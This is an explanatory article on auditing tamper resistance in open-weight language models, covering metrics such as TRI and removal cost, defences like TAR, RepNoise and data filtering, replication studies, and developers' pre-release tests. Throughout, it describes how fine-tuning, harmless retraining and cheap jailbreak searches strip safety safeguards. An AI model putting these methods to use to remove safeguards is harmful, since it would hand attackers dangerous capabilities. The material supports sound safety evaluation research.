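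The remaining option is to choose a level of harm and report the removal cost C(h, d), which is the cost of reaching that level. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) estimated a similar cost in dollars for jailbreaking models that companies run on their own servers. The threshold was a jailbreak that worked on at least 75% of the dangerous requests in a subject. For chemistry requests to Grok 4.5, the estimated cost was $102 for an attacker who discards weak candidates after a quick check and $719 for one who tests every candidate in full. A cost figure therefore depends on how efficiently the simulated attacker spends money, which the tester should describe.

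Testers can also report an area alongside the smallest successful budget. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) reports both for programs that decide whether evidence of a security flaw is genuine, as an attacker controls a growing share of the text those programs read. It divides the area by the width of the budget range and treats each smallest successful budget it finds as an upper bound on the true minimum.

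### How TamperTest works

Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned each of their eleven models in four ways, all using biology material for at least part of the training. They tested the models before the attack and after every 100 steps, up to step 500. At each point t they measured two things:

- Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge. A model that gets 30% of the questions right has a safety of 0.70.
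- Capability is the model's average accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, a broad exam; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and ARC, which covers science.

They multiply the two, and call the area under the resulting curve the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Multiplying safety by capability at each step means that a model has to be safe and capable at the same time to score well. Suppose a model scores 1 for safety and 0 for capability during the first half of an attack, and the reverse during the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25, while multiplying at each step and then averaging gives 0.

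| Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

To get these scores, Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided the printed integral by the number of steps, although they don't mention it. Every published score is below 1, but with T at 500 steps, the integral alone would give a model that averaged 0.358 a score of 179. Anyone who repeats the test with a different T needs to know about the division.

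The paper also gives two scores for the TAR model, 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text. The model comes last either way, but 0.161 conflicts with another of the paper's results. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the average of safety times capability cannot exceed average capability, which is reported as 0.144 for this model. Unless the figures were scaled differently, this rules out 0.161, while rounding could explain 0.145.

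Small differences in the table mean little. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell from 0.314 to 0.292, even though the attack then used half as much data. That drop of 0.022 would move the model from fifth place to sixth, and it is more than four times the LAT model's 0.005 lead over Llama 3.1 8B. Dahlgren and Muhamed call the measure stable because the drop is small next to the full range of scores, from 0.145 to 0.358, which is fair when comparing the top of the table with the bottom. Each test also had only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, though using the same questions for every model removes some of that error from comparisons.

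### What the TamperTest score rewards

Because safety is scored as one minus accuracy, every wrong answer counts as safe, whatever the reason. The questions rarely trigger refusals, and eight of the eleven models had no added defence. For those eight, the starting score mostly reflects the model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

Suppose a model with no safeguards answers the same share *a* of questions correctly in hazardous biology and in everything else. If the attack changes nothing, the model's TRI is (1 − a) × a. This is 0.25 for a mediocre model with a = 0.5 and 0.09 for an excellent one with a = 0.9. The mediocre model looks almost three times as resistant, although neither model had safeguards to remove. The Qwen3 scores rise and then fall with model size (0.277, 0.334 and 0.284), as one would expect from this formula, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

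A model should get some credit for lacking dangerous knowledge. If its accuracy is still low after the attack, it is less useful for causing harm, and its developer may have filtered the training data for that purpose. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini's carefully chosen training data may explain its high score. But the credit should depend on the knowledge the model has after someone has tried hard to teach it. To show how much the attack taught the model, a tester can publish the accuracy before the attack next to the highest accuracy during it.

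Some wrong answers don't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, meaning it got only about 8% of the questions right, while a model guessing among four options would get 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. Qi and colleagues found that the same version of TAR gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 5% on school mathematics, compared with 74% for the undefended model. An earlier version scored about 25% on the hazardous biology exam in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

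A model's TRI falls when an attack ruins its capabilities, which makes the model look poorly defended even though some defences aim for this collapse. If safety stays at 0.70 while capability drops from 0.70 to 0.20, the score at that point falls from 0.49 to 0.14, although the attacker has gained no dangerous knowledge and has lost most of the model's usefulness. A low TRI can also mean that the defence had already damaged the model before the attack.

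### A ranking that depends on the summary

Consider two invented models, P and Q, whose capability stays at 0.7 throughout. The table shows their safety at each test.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Model Q | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

P's score stays level for 400 steps and then drops sharply, while Q's drops early and then stays level. To find the TRI, the tester joins the points with straight lines, calculates the area under them and divides by 500. P averages 0.49 over each of the first four intervals and 0.35 over the last, so its TRI is (4 × 0.49 + 0.35) ÷ 5 = 0.462. Q's TRI is (0.42 + 4 × 0.35) ÷ 5 = 0.364.

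| Summary | Model P | Model Q | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at step 500 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Q |
| TRI | 0.462 | 0.364 | P |
| First test with safety at or below 0.55 | Step 500 | Step 100 | P |
| First test with safety at or below 0.40 | Step 500 | Not reached | Q |

All of these figures are correct. Q is safer against an attacker who can run all 500 steps. P is safer against one who has to stop at step 400, but few attackers would have to. At the round prices used earlier, a 500-step attack of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $0.80 in computing, so the extra 400 steps that P lasts would cost the attacker about 64 cents.

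The TRI also depends on where the tester stops. If both models stayed at their final levels, Q's score would overtake P's at step 850, and by step 5,000 the scores would be 0.235 for P and 0.351 for Q. Changing the horizontal axis from steps to dollars, or from an ordinary scale to a logarithmic one, could also reverse the order. An area can still help researchers compare defences under one fixed attack, because a single odd reading affects it less. But a developer can't learn from an area of 0.4 who could remove the safeguards or how harmful the model would then be.

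The main figures should therefore be the removal cost at a stated level of harm and the worst harm found at the full budget. The audit should report the curve alongside them because any single threshold is partly arbitrary, as the results for 0.55 and 0.40 show.

### When no attack succeeds

If no attack removes the safeguards, there is no removal cost to report. The tester should write "not removed within the budget" and give the budget, the classes of attack and the number of tries. Reporting the budget as the cost would make a model look tougher just because its tester spent more. If one tester stops at $500 and another at $5,000, and both fail, those amounts don't show which model is tougher.

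Safes are rated in a similar way. As Qi and colleagues point out, a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

A failed search gives a weak statistical bound on how often tries succeed. If *n* independent random tries all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no more than about 3 ÷ *n*. Suppose a tester tries 40 random settings at $50 each and none works. Up to about 7% of settings could still work. If 7% did, an attacker choosing at random would need about 14 tries on average and spend $700. The tester has spent $2,000 but can rule out only an average cost below about $700. Automatic searches don't choose their settings independently, so this bound wouldn't strictly apply to them.

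Timm and colleagues use this rule for models on which they found no jailbreak that met their threshold, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and report a cost of more than $14,200. This bound applies to the average cost of a random search through their own collection of techniques, and skilled searchers can do far better. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations met the threshold, compared with 385 of 500 expert-built combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. The experts' combinations also failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence than the random search alone, but Timm and colleagues still warn that this "does not guarantee security".

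A failed tampering search has the same limits. It is not a proof of safety, which nobody has for a current model.

### Variation between runs

Random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, also affect the result. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five copies of each model on each dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harm score was 0.73 with one random seed (the number that determines those choices) and 0.82 with another.

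Differences between runs of the same attack can change which defence looks better. Suppose a tester runs an attack three times against each of two defences. The harm scores are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.40 for defence A, and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25 for defence B. A tester who stopped after the first run would prefer defence A, which does worse in the other two runs and on average.

They can also make a broken defence look effective. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks five times each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score on the hazardous biology exam to about 45%. Those results fell within the range Qi and colleagues found, but the best of the five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

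An audit that reports the worst result may be reporting one that is partly due to chance. A training run may happen to produce an unusually harmful model, which is a real danger because the attacker can keep and share the altered weights. But a model may also score high only on the particular questions in the test, in which case the result overstates the danger. The tester should therefore test the most harmful version again on new questions, then repeat its training several times to see how often the attack works.

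The number of repeats also has to be the same for every model, or a model could look worse simply because its tester ran the attack more often. If harm scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five runs will average about 0.06 above the mean, and the best of 40 about 0.11 above it.

### A one-page report form

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, is a precedent for part of such a form. It requires developers to state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, developers must also describe how rigorous those attempts were, for example by reporting the time spent on them.

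The form below adds what a tampering audit needs. Its entries describe an invented 30-billion-parameter chat model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model tested | The exact weights planned for release, and three compressed copies |
| Safeguard | Refusal training only |
| Main result | Harm score of 0.7 reached for $640, with a capability penalty of at most 10% |
| Harm measure | Average score from 0 to 1 on 300 confidential questions, with the grader's name and version |
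| Attack classes and tries | Hostile fine-tuning: 120 tries, 9 reached 0.7 within the 10% limit. Ordinary fine-tuning: 40 tries, highest score 0.33. Methods that need no training: 40 tries, highest score 0.45. Quantisation: 3 copies, highest score 0.11 |
| Budget | Up to $5,000 of computing per run, at December 2026 prices. The whole search cost $110,000 and took two people six weeks |
| Penalty limits | 5%, 10% and 20% on a general exam |
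| Uncertainty | Margin of about 0.05 on each harm score. In five repeats of the $640 attack, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and three reached 0.7 |
| Capability before the attack | General exam: 73% without the safeguard, 72% with it |
| Capability after removal | General exam: 66%. Expert-marked answers in the dangerous subject: 41% of the essential points correct, compared with 44% for a version without safety training |
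| Not tested | Pruning, merging, distillation, prompts, languages other than English, attackers with private expert data, runs above $5,000 |

The curve goes underneath. Each entry is the highest harm score that the testers found at that budget or less.

| Budget for one run | Penalty up to 5% | Penalty up to 10% | Penalty up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $100 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
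| $1,000 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| $5,000 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| **Cost of reaching 0.7** | Not reached | $640 | $210 |

Three of the five repeats succeeded, so someone who already knew the settings would spend about $1,070 on average, rather than $640, to get a version that reached 0.7. That estimate is rough because it rests on five runs.

The "not reached" entry in the 5% column is a near miss. The highest score there was 0.66, with a margin of error of 0.05, so the true figure could be above 0.7. The testers should run more tries with mild settings before anyone relies on that result.

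The expert marking matters more than the general exam in this case. The altered model gets nearly as many of the essential points right as a version that never had safety training, so removing the refusals reduced the model's dangerous ability very little. Finding out whether 41% is enough to help someone cause harm would take a study with human volunteers.

The $640 is still only an upper bound on the cost of removing the refusals. If someone found a merge that removed them for $20, the form would need a new main result.

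## Whether an audit can tell strong safeguards from weak ones

An audit can help a developer choose between safeguards only if better safeguards get better results, and TamperBench gives little sign that they do. Hossain and colleagues attacked several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had no added defences, and each one's average harm score after hostile attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85. Changing the random seed can move a harm score by more than the difference between these models. A developer who measures 0.85 learns that the safeguards can be removed, which matters for the release, but can't tell whether work on a better defence made a difference.

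Either current safeguards are about equally weak, or the attacks are so strong that they hide differences that weaker attacks would reveal. To find out which, researchers need safeguards that should be stronger. They have mostly tried to build these by training a model against simulated attacks or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR came last in TamperTest and removed much of its model's general ability, but in 2024 it seemed to show that a safeguard could survive hostile fine-tuning.

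The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text. Then a program rehearses attacks, over 750 rounds in the main experiments. In each round it does the following:

1. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. It measures how confidently the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have left the copy less confident.
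4. It also adjusts them to keep the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

As a formula, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous material, L_retain is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between the two terms. Ordinary safety training has no term like L_TR because it targets only how the model behaves before anyone changes it.

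The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. With the first version Tamirisa and colleagues tried, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker then recovered. When they switched to a version that rewards uncertainty in the attacked copy, the simulated attacker failed throughout its 64 steps.

TAR appeared to resist tampering much better than four other defences on the biology part of WMDP, the exam on hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. An undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The other defences lowered the score to between 30% and 50%, but it averaged 61% to 66% after fine-tuning attacks. TAR lowered it to 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% after the attacks. TAR helped much less with refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model and 72.5% of the time against one with ordinary refusal training.

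### What changed when other people ran the tests

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, a defence from Rosati's group, pushes the model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a Llama 2 model with this defence still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

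Qi and colleagues used the defended models that the two teams had published, and only fine-tuning attacks, which both teams claimed to resist. Their changes were small:

| What they changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random order of the training examples, over five runs | In two of the original settings, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model | In all three attacks, the best run scored above 60% on the biology exam |
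| The software that runs the training | The attack matched the undefended model more consistently | Attacks became more stable and generally more successful |
| The training material, which was now harmless | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | The biology score largely recovered |

The original code for RepNoise fed in the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the test would always have given the same reassuring result.

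TAR's protection seemed to depend on a severe disruption in the first few steps of training, similar to one its developers had tried to eliminate. When Qi and colleagues chose settings that avoided the disruption, the attack succeeded every time. They found these settings by studying how the defence worked, which is quicker than searching at random, and an auditor could do the same.

The most damaging result came from training on harmless material. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has lost information, training on unrelated text should not bring it back. In both models it came back, so the defences had hidden the information rather than removed it. The number of harmful training steps a model withstands is a poor measure of such a defence, since an attacker may not need harmful material.

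Restricting biology also weakened refusals of other harmful questions, which an auditor who checked only biology would have missed. On two tests of general harmful questions, the later TAR model answered 32%, up from 22%, and 19%, up from 4%.

In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. Most of their attacks ran for 500 steps, and they acknowledge that the protection varies with the kind of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found the same gap between developers' claims and outside tests across the field. Who runs the test can therefore affect the result more than which defence is tested. TAR's first evaluation showed a large difference between strong and weak safeguards, but much of it came from how the developers ran the attacks.

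### Seven defences at two attack strengths

In a broader comparison, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences (Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, TAR and T-Vaccine) and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings the original papers recommended. They then attacked all 21 defended models with the full suite.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the defenses Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models tested. CTRL and T-Vaccine mostly made the Llama models less capable.

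One could object that these defences were never meant for such strong attacks, or that the recommended settings did not suit the new models. Hossain and colleagues tested both possibilities with Booster, which trains a model to react less to harmful fine-tuning, and with another team's version of TAR. They weakened the fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and searched for the settings of each defence that worked best against it. Then they searched again for the best attack on each tuned model, at both strengths. These are the harm scores they highlight:

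| Defence and model | Weakened attack, before tuning | Weakened attack, after tuning | Full-strength attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

The attacker got a new search for attack settings, so the 0.07 does not just come from fitting the defence to one set of them. Tuned Booster does protect Qwen3-8B against attacks of this size. In most cases, tuning also reduced how much the defences hurt the models' performance. Booster, for example, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the MMLU-Pro exam by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after.

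But these attacks are tiny. With eight examples per batch, 64 steps use 512 examples, about ten of them harmful. That limit might be realistic for a customer of a fine-tuning service that screens uploads, or for a company that has a few bad examples in its own data. Someone who downloads the weights can use as much harmful data as they can find and train for as long as they like. The 0.07 is therefore evidence about accidental loss of safeguards, and an audit should report it as such.

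These results complicate the choice of attack budget. At a budget of zero, most models with refusal training look safe, and under a full-strength attack they all look unsafe, so only the budgets in between separate them. If an auditor picks a budget because it separates the models, the differences would be real, but they might not matter to any attacker the developer is worried about.

It makes more sense to set the budget by what attackers can afford and to use smaller budgets for diagnosis. If the curves for two defences differ at $1 and meet at $5, the better defence adds only about $4 to the cost of an attack, which is negligible. Hossain and colleagues tested only two attack strengths, so it isn't known at what point between them Booster stops working.

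If every safeguard fails at the full budget, that result still helps someone decide whether to release a model. But a developer also needs results at smaller budgets to see which research is making progress.

### Filtering the training data

The best evidence that some safeguards are much stronger than others comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of some of them.

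The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The strict version removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final training stage and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

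The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but far worse on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology exam, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

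They then fine-tuned the models on text about hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and for more than ten times longer than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. By Qi and colleagues' criterion, the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not just hidden.

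The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost $68 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think data is the real obstacle. The hazardous-knowledge collection they used and its exams had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. But they write that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data relates to the damage it does.

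The models were modest, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the exam and gave none of the models chat training. They also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

### When the attacker supplies the information

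Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, which is a reason to use both. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

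*Deep Ignorance* points out that if a model can look something up, the person using it could do the same, so the model may add little. This is fair for a question whose answer is in one abstract, but less convincing for a task that requires combining dozens of papers and noticing where they conflict, which a strong model might do much better than a novice. The paper's models were too weak to test this. An audit of a filtered model should therefore include a test in which the tester supplies relevant documents, ideally with a task that requires more than finding a sentence in them.

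### Later tests of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues think other kinds of tampering would likely elicit more from their models than the attacks they tried. Later work supports filtering but gives very different estimates of how much it helps.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. They found that removing only the words and phrases made the largest model as bad at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. For removing whole documents, the factor was about 30.

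Those figures measure how much the filter removed, but an audit needs to measure how hard it is to restore, and they are a poor guide to that. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the same models on medical text, the model with words removed needed about 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. The model with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as many. The advantage of removing words over removing documents was more than 200 to 1 by the first measure but about 9 to 1 by the second.

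Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine and made the attacker's effort their main result. They counted the tokens of medical papers needed before each model could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model they used whichever attack settings got there soonest. Besides filtering, they tested a new defence that works during pre-training. Every 50 steps, the program takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The table gives the tokens needed, in millions:

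| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Words filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

This is the clearest case so far of a measure of removal effort separating strong safeguards from weak ones. At the largest size, overcoming the new defence took about 20 times as many tokens as overcoming filtering alone, and nearly 14 times as many as overcoming filtering with RMU. Testing only the untampered models would have favoured the weaker safeguard in two comparisons. Before the attack, the RMU model was slightly worse at medical questions than the model with the new defence. One variant of the defence also raised the error on medical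 text about three times as much as another, but withstood less fine-tuning.

The absolute amounts are tiny, though. By the usual rule of thumb, 2.09 million tokens on a model of this size cost less than three cents of computing at $2 per 10¹⁸ operations, and 0.10 million cost about a tenth of a cent. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested failed within their attack budget. They also note that the models are small, that they pre-trained each one only once, and that medicine may not behave like a hazardous subject. They tested their own defence, and the record of TAR and RepNoise is a reason to wait for someone else to test it.

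Filtering fails after 0.10 million tokens here but holds for 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two studies defined failure differently. The test here was how well the model predicted medical papers, which can improve as it picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also almost seven times larger and had far more training. Results differ somewhat even between studies that defined failure the same way. Removing words instead of documents multiplied the number of tokens the attacker needed by about nine in Rathi and Radford's largest model but by only about two in Glarou and Jaggi's.

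Filters also make mistakes, and a model may learn a lot from a few missed documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining what the model learns from flagged text to a chosen part of its weights, so the developer can remove that part later. In a test with biology articles from Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep than filtering did, when both removed the same amount of biology knowledge. An auditor would want to know whether fine-tuning on harmless data brings the removed knowledge back.

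### One scale for refusal and missing knowledge

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, ranks the main safeguards by how many fine-tuning steps they withstand. In its ranking, refusal training lasts a few steps, TAR lasts hundreds, and filtering is the biggest advance. The order is plausible, at least for refusal and filtering, but the step counts don't measure the same thing. An attacker removing refusal training stops once the model answers, while one undoing filtering has to continue until the model has learned the subject, using specialist text that may be hard to get. Putting documents in the prompt takes no fine-tuning steps, and neither do the training-free methods in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

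Auditors can compare different safeguards by the dollar cost of removing them if the harm score counts only correct help and the cost includes data. Suppose removing a model's refusals costs $50, and restoring its knowledge of a filtered subject costs $68 for computing and $20,000 for data. An attacker who has to do both pays at least the larger cost, $20,068, and, if neither attack undoes the other, at most the sum, $20,118.

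| What the attacker wants | What stands in the way | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a subject the developer did not filter | Refusals | $50 |
| Help with a filtered subject, using documents the attacker already has | Refusals | $50 |
| Help with a filtered subject, without such documents | Refusals and missing knowledge | About $20,100 |

The effort needed to remove safeguards can therefore vary from one harm to another within the same model, so a single figure for the whole model would mislead. Filtering covers only the subjects that the developer filtered out. It may not suit harms that need no special knowledge, such as abuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that other teams who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak, and suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies.

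Developers can combine the two safeguards. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Both safeguards can in principle be measured in dollars, but the $20,000 in the example is a guess, and it makes up nearly the whole cost in that row. It would also fall if another open model could supply the missing material. Until someone measures what suitable data costs, an audit should report three results for each dangerous subject: the cost of making the model comply, the cost of restoring missing knowledge (with the price of data listed separately), and the model's score when the tester supplies documents.

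The auditor also has to find out whether a safeguard removed knowledge or only hid it, since developers may describe hidden knowledge as removed. One check that takes little compute is to fine-tune the model on harmless, unrelated text and repeat the exam. A sharp rise in the score, as with TAR and RepNoise, shows that the knowledge was only hidden. If the score stays flat, the knowledge may be missing, or the developer may have hidden it in a way that this training did not disturb, so the auditor still needs to run the hostile attacks.

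## What developers have tested before releasing weights

Few developers have published adversarial tests of their own models. OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. A year later, Thinking Machines described its safety tests of Inkling in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The three sets of tests differ most in whether the testers changed the model's weights.

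| Question | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests? | OpenAI, with one outside partner | Thinking Machines and four outside organisations | Concordia AI |
| When did the results appear? | On the day of release | A summary on the day of release, more 16 days later | 15 weeks after release |
| Did anyone change the weights? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What could the attacker spend on tampering? | Millions of dollars in computing | Not published | Nothing, as the tests used only prompts |
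| Are there scores for the altered model? | Yes | Not published | No |
| Is there a removal cost? | No | No | No |

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In OpenAI's risk framework, a model with "High" capability in biology gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

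The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, a strong training system, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since the original training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour used earlier. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few attackers could match.

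The developers made one altered version of the model by removing only its refusals. This version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. For other versions, they also trained the model to be better at biology or at cyberattacks.

They compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking):

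| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Written answers on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

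On the questions requiring written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' approximate 20%. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

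OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models, so the study provides no worst case for them. The comparison therefore understates how dangerous they could become and overstates what gpt-oss adds, which errs on the side of caution for a release decision.

Training gpt-oss for cyberattacks raised its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version did worse than o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The released model never refused a request in these tests, so training had no refusals to remove. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be risky for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

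The study also includes a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pre-training text and roughly halved several collections of biology data. It removed the refusals of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained without the halving, and the two then did about equally well on biology. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving a collection still leaves the model much to learn from, whereas the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document it flagged. Casper and colleagues likewise suggest that the details of a filter matter.

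OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after the hostile fine-tuning. The researchers wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. They judged the marginal risk small. They also judged the measurements noisy, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple and most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. They had not tried to restore the material the filter had removed.

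### Why the study gives no removal cost

OpenAI measured the worst harm at a very large budget and did not look for the smallest budget that would remove the model's refusals. The researchers report that removing them took only mild tuning of the training settings, which suggests it needed far less than the assumed budget. But the study's main text doesn't give the number of training steps or chip-hours they used.

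How easily the refusals could be removed hardly mattered for OpenAI's decision, since it makes little difference if a model without them is not dangerous enough to worry about. This is a good reason to test the worst case first. If the altered model scores low, the developer can skip the expensive search for the easiest attack.

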